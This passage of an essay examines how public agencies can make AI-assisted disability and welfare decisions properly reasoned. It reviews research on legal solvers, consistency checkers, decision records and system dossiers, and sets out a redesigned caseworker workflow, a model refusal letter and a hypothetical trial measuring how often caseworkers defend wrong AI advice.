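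The extra structure did not reduce accuracy. On 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT scored 0.828 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false matches, against 0.776 for the best rival using the same language model. A clinician who compared explanations without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's in 24 of 32 comparisons and a rival's in three. Only one clinician made these comparisons, and all the patient records were synthetic.

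VERDICT's mistakes are more informative than its score. Its answer differed from the official one on 59 of the 363 pairs. Of these differences, 31 came from different assumptions about missing information and only ten from misread text. The hardest part was deciding what to assume when a record lacks information, and a solver can't make that decision for an agency.

Its pivotal conditions can also be incomplete. If the man can both cook and wash, losing either ability would entitle him to the allowance. The solver only has to return one of these changes, so he might learn about cooking and never mention washing. The researchers also warn that a solver's output may look authoritative even when a language model has misread the file.

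### Rules that call for judgment

Before a solver can apply the allowance rule, somebody has to decide whether a man who showers with the help of a seat washes "unaided". *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) describes similar problems in a rule that looks like simple arithmetic. EU law lets lorry drivers drive for nine hours a day, or up to ten hours on two days a week. But a driving period that starts on Sunday and ends on Monday could belong to either week, and whether the driver has broken the law may depend on which week it is assigned to. The programmer has to choose the week, usually without giving a reason.

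Writing such a law in a formal language would make that choice explicit and make it possible to prove mathematically that the software follows the law. But Guintchev and colleagues argue that the formal version would still not give the reasons for a particular decision. Few citizens or officials could read it. Their study also leaves out discretionary powers, where an official must weigh considerations that no formula lists.

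A solver could check whether Ms Tramp's kiosk application was complete and whether she had paid the fee, but it couldn't determine whether the kiosk was contrary to the public interest unless somebody had first reduced the public interest to a list of conditions. The authority would then have to defend that list.

### Checking the letter against the statute

Another approach checks the notice that explains a decision, without changing the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a checker for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translates the regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source paragraph. It also translates the notice the county sends the applicant into the same vocabulary. A solver then checks whether the rules, the facts and the notice are consistent.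 If they aren't, it lists the provisions involved in the conflict.

In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The checker compared this with a limit of $2,082 and passed the notice. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the same reason, the checker reported a conflict and identified the right paragraph.

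The programme has a lower income limit for ordinary applicants and a higher one for people in a special category. The county's own calculation used the lower limit, $1,354. This man's income exceeded both, so the choice of limit made no difference. For someone with an income of $1,700, it could decide the case, and a checker that encoded the wrong limit would approve a faulty letter.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla ran the same test on 50 appeal cases, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. The checker gave the right verdict about 98% of the time but was less reliable at finding the right provisions, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Reversing the outcome can create errors that a county is unlikely to make, such as awarding benefits because somebody earns too much. The test did not include more plausible faults, such as an irrelevant or missing reason.

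A letter that omits a necessary reason could still pass a consistency check. Suppose a letter refuses the allowance because the man cooks alone, and the file doesn't mention washing. The letter is consistent with the statute, since he may be able to wash too. The agency should instead use the solver to check whether he could still be entitled if everything in the letter were true. He could be if he cannot wash, so the letter's reasons are incomplete. Neither check would reveal that the therapist's report doesn't mention him cooking, because the solver treats the facts it receives as true.

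Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla recognise that welfare law contains vague standards, discretion and exceptions that their rules can't fully capture. They offer the checker as an aid to reviewers. It would help most in catching letters that skip a fixed criterion and least in judging whether a caseworker weighed conflicting evidence sensibly.

### What the record has to preserve

A letter can satisfy a checker and still hide how the caseworker reached her decision. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, sets out what a record of a decision should contain. It should be true, and a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, challenge it, and either repeat it or see why that is impossible. Brandes turns this into ten questions:

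- What did somebody claim?
- Why was the claim in doubt?
- What evidence did the decision rest on?
- Who decided?
- Which rule applied, and how?
- What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold?
- What does the result not establish?
- What has to remain true for it to hold?
- Can anyone repeat the decision?
- Where, and on what grounds, can people challenge it?

Brandes classifies a model's output as evidence and asks for a separate statement of who adopted it and under which rule. The record would list the model's score of 0.72 as evidence the caseworker received rather than as her finding.

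Software can check the form of such a record but not its truth. Brandes's original format accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Stricter checks caught the blanks but missed a record he had falsified to make a disputed decision look unanimous. Exposing the falsification would take a second record that the decision maker doesn't control, such as a computer log.

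People also fill in compulsory fields without giving the information requested. Brandes examined 25 real statements that online platforms had submitted to an EU database to explain why they restricted content. In 18 of them, the platform didn't explain in the free text why the item broke the rule. One had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades. But an agency that adds a box headed "My reasons for agreeing" should expect some caseworkers to fill it in without giving a reason.

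### Documenting the system as well as the case

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a separate file about the AI system, called a Model and System Dossier. It would record what the system is for, whether officials actually use their discretion to depart from it, which data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how its explanations are known to fail, and who is responsible for it. It would also log every change. If retraining made a system rely on medical evidence instead of work history, the agency would have to announce this, because applicants would need to send different evidence.

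Courts would then presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had properly audited the system. Challengers could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed. Caputo prefers this to asking agencies to explain each output in words a court can follow, because he thinks that would encourage them to make up reasons afterwards.

The dossier suits the agency's duty to justify using the system, and it could include the results of the inquiries Huq wants authorities to make. But it can't justify an individual refusal. Caputo suggests that officials should write their own reasons for the highest-stakes decisions, which should probably include refusing someone a disability allowance.

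He also suggests monitoring how often officials override the system, on the theory that someone who never does so isn't really reviewing its advice. A lack of overrides is a useful warning sign, but an official may also agree every time because the advice is good. To tell the difference, an agency needs cases where it knows the advice is wrong.

Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published practical guidance on these questions in 2020. *Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) condenses it into a workbook that describes six kinds of explanation: the reasons for the decision, who is responsible, which data the system used, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and wider impact. If a person was meaningfully involved, the organisation must also explain how and why that person reached their judgment. Staff should check whether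 the correlations in the model make sense for the case they are considering.

The workbook is not a statutory code and sets no pass mark. It also asks organisations to translate a model's workings into "easily understandable reasons", which could make a mere correlation sound like a reason for refusal. For example, a caseworker might translate "no hospital visit in a year" as "there is no recent medical evidence of your difficulties". The workbook's advice to check each correlation against the case should prevent this, if the caseworker has time to follow it.

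### Evidence before advice

All of these designs can still show the caseworker a recommendation before she has read the file. An alternative called evaluative AI presents competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) explains this approach, but it is a position paper and reports no experiment.

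Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested a similar idea on 290 people in the UK. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The researchers measured each person's threshold, which is how much evidence they needed before saying yes. A recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 from a baseline of 1.16, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation made no statistically clear difference.

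Hiding the recommendation did not improve accuracy, which was about the same in every group. It also took people longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Word puzzles are also very different from disability claims. But a caseworker's threshold for accepting evidence matters even if her accuracy does not change. If a score leads her to accept weaker evidence that a man can cook, she is applying a lower standard than the statute sets.

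### The caseworker's file, reworked

The agency could combine the best parts of these designs, starting with who may ask for reasons:

| Who may ask | What they may ask |
|---|---|
| The applicant | Which findings led to the refusal, and how can he dispute them? |
| A tribunal | Did the caseworker apply the statutory test to the evidence, and were these her real reasons? |
| A data protection regulator | What did the system do with his data, and how far did it affect the result? |
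| A court reviewing the whole scheme | Should the agency be using this system at all? |

The applicant and the tribunal need findings about cooking and washing. The regulator needs a true account of the score. The court needs something like Caputo's dossier, which the agency can prepare once for all its cases.

When the caseworker opens the application, she sees no score and no recommendation. The screen lists the evidence on each criterion in the statute, and each page number opens that page beside the table. In this invented file, it shows:

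| Criterion | Evidence that he can | Evidence that he cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks unaided on most days | The therapist watched him cook a meal alone (page 4) | His diary says his sister cooked on 8 of 28 days because his hands hurt (pages 17–18) |
| Washes unaided on most days | The therapist reports that he showers alone, using a seat (page 5) | His diary says his sister helped him on 3 of 28 days (pages 17–18) |

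Placing the pages beside the table should encourage the caseworker to read them, as it probably did in Warren and colleagues' experiment. A language model could compile the table, but it might miss a page. If it had missed the diary, the table would have made the case for refusal look stronger than it was. The caseworker therefore needs the whole file, and the agency should test the table for omissions.

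She now has to interpret the statute, which doesn't specify whether a man qualifies if he cannot cook on some days and cannot wash on others. This makes no difference here, because even if none of the bad days overlap, he had trouble on 11 of the 28 days, which is fewer than half. It is harder to decide whether his shower seat counts as aid. The agency's guidance defines "unaided" as without help from another person, so she decides that it doesn't. She records this as a judgment the applicant could reasonably dispute.

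She writes her finding in her own words, with page numbers. The system timestamps it at 10:42 and only then shows her a separate panel headed "What moved the score". The panel gives the score of 0.72 and its breakdown into hospital visits, earlier refusals and postcode, labelled as estimates that compare him with the average applicant. It also shows that running the adviser again without the hospital item reverses the recommendation. *Visible Reasoning* (2026) describes a prototype of this kind, which ranks the sources that influenced a recommendation and lets the user exclude one and run it again. Its 50 testers, all with a background in computing, gave a thumbs up or down on whether the ranking helped them understand and trust the advice. These ratings don't establish whether the prototype would improve anyone's decisions or reasons.

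The panel contains nothing about cooking or washing, so it gives her no reason to change her finding, and she records that she has left it unchanged. If the adviser had recommended the allowance, she might have gone back to the file to see what she had missed. She could properly change her mind because of something she found there, but not because of the score alone.

Disclosing the postcode does not make it acceptable. The agency still has to justify using it or take it out of the model.

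The agency then keeps the evidence table, both of her entries, the panel, the version of the adviser, the letter, and a log of the pages she opened and when. The log matters because she doesn't write it herself. It can show whether she opened page 4, but not whether she read it carefully.

### The letter before and after

On the old screen, the hurried caseworker would have seen the score and the paragraph about the therapist's report, and sent this:

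> We have refused your application for the disability allowance. The therapist's report shows that you cook alone. You can appeal within 28 days.

On the new one, she could send this:

> You qualify for the allowance if, on most days, you cannot cook or cannot wash without help from another person. I have decided that you can do both without help on most days. The therapist watched you cook a meal alone (page 4) and says that you shower alone, using a seat (page 5). You wrote in your diary that your sister cooked for you on 8 of 28 days and helped you wash on 3 (pages 17–18). I accept this. Even if those were all different days, you managed without her on 17 of the 28. Under our guidance, using a seat does not count as help from another person. If you think that is wrong, you can say so in an appeal. A computer system also recommended refusal. I recorded my decision before I saw its recommendation,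 and I did not change it afterwards. We estimate that three things raised your score most, compared with the average applicant: no hospital visit in the past year, two earlier refusals, and your postcode. I did not use them as reasons. Please tell us if any of them is wrong. You can appeal within 28 days.

Both letters are refusals, but the first gives him almost nothing to dispute because it doesn't mention washing or disclose the score. The second lets him dispute the therapist's account, the count of days, the meaning of "unaided" or the data behind the score. It also contains the facts, the provision and an argument connecting them, which Górski asks for in a legal justification.

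The redesign is meant for hurried caseworkers, since a careful one could have written the findings in the second letter without the software. A hurried caseworker could still type a stock phrase into the box without thinking, but the log would contradict her. The redesign also takes more of her time. A table that finds the right pages may save some of that time, but the agency would have to measure whether it does. If the agency lets a language model draft her finding from the table, she will again be signing reasons that aren't her own.

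### Testing for well-defended mistakes

An agency can't tell from a few impressive letters whether a design like this works. It needs to know how often caseworkers follow wrong advice and then defend it successfully, which it could measure in a trial with 200 cases:

1. Two experienced adjudicators, working without the adviser, agree on the right result in 200 closed files.
2. The adviser gives correct advice on 160 files and wrong advice on 40. The wrong advice includes both refusals and awards, and uses the adviser's real mistakes where possible, because planted ones may be easier to spot.
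3. Caseworkers decide the cases at their normal speed and write the letters. They don't know how many recommendations are wrong. Another group decides the same files without the adviser.
4. Graders with tribunal experience read each letter beside the statute and decide whether its reasons are adequate. They don't see the file, the advice or the right result.
5. Technicians separately test whether each of the adviser's explanations is faithful, by changing or deleting the facts it cites and running the adviser again.

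The results might look like this:

| Advice | Caseworker's response | Cases | Letters with adequate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Followed | 150 | 140 |
| Correct | Rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Followed | 24 | 18 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 200 | 178 |

The graders approve 178 of the 200 letters, or 89%. An agency that measured only the quality of letters would be delighted. But 18 of those letters defend a mistake:

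defended wrong advice = wrong recommendations signed with adequate reasons ÷ all wrong recommendations = 18 ÷ 40 = 45%

Some of those mistakes would have happened without the adviser. Suppose the group without it reaches the wrong result but justifies it adequately in 8 of the same 40 files, or 20%. The adviser then seems to raise the rate of such mistakes by 25 percentage points. With only 40 files, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 45 points, so the agency would want a larger trial before relying on the exact figure.

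The 45% doesn't tell the agency what to fix. For that, it needs the technicians' results for the same 40 cases. Suppose the adviser's explanation was faithful in half of them:

| Adviser's explanation | Wrong recommendations | Signed with adequate reasons | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Unfaithful | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All | 40 | 18 | 45% |

The faithfulness test alone would give a score of 50% on these cases, without showing whether the false explanations had misled anyone. The graders alone would count all 18 letters as successes. Together, the results suggest that false explanations are helping wrong advice go unnoticed. A caseworker has a reason to distrust a score if she sees that it is based on hospital visits, but if she is given an invented paragraph about cooking instead, she can use that in her letter.

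If caseworkers had instead defended 9 of the 20 in each row, the faithfulness score would still be 50% and the rate of defended wrong advice would still be 45%. But accurate explanations would not have lowered that rate, so making more of them accurate would probably not help. The agency would do better to hide the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her finding, or to give her more time. Caseworkers could defend wrong advice even from an adviser with a perfect faithfulness score, if they ignored its explanations and found their reasons elsewhere in the file.

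However, the two rows may differ for other reasons. Complicated files, for example, might produce both unfaithful explanations and mistakes that are hard to spot. To rule this out, the agency could give caseworkers the same files and randomly show them either the adviser's usual explanation or one that has passed the faithfulness test. It could compare the old and new screens in the same way.

The agency should also track how often caseworkers reject correct advice. If they never trusted the adviser, they would not defend its wrong advice, but they would reject its good advice too. In the invented trial, they rejected 10 of the 160 correct recommendations, and a redesign that raised this number to 60 would be hard to justify.

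Graders who see only the letter can't tell whether its facts are true, so they should grade the 18 letters again with the file open. Suppose they now reject 12. A tribunal would probably catch the mistakes in those letters too, but only if the applicants appealed. The other six would probably survive an appeal. The page logs can also be used to check whether caseworkers gave their real reasons, since a caseworker who cites page 4 without having opened it has not done so.

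The trial leaves out cases in which the adjudicators can't agree on the right result. These cases often require a judgment, such as whether a shower seat counts as help. The agency can check only whether caseworkers handling them identify the disputed point, address the evidence on both sides, and treat similar applicants alike.

If decision makers defend wrong advice too often, the agency should withdraw or redesign the adviser. It should decide before the trial what rate is too high, because once it has paid for the system and seen the results, it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds.
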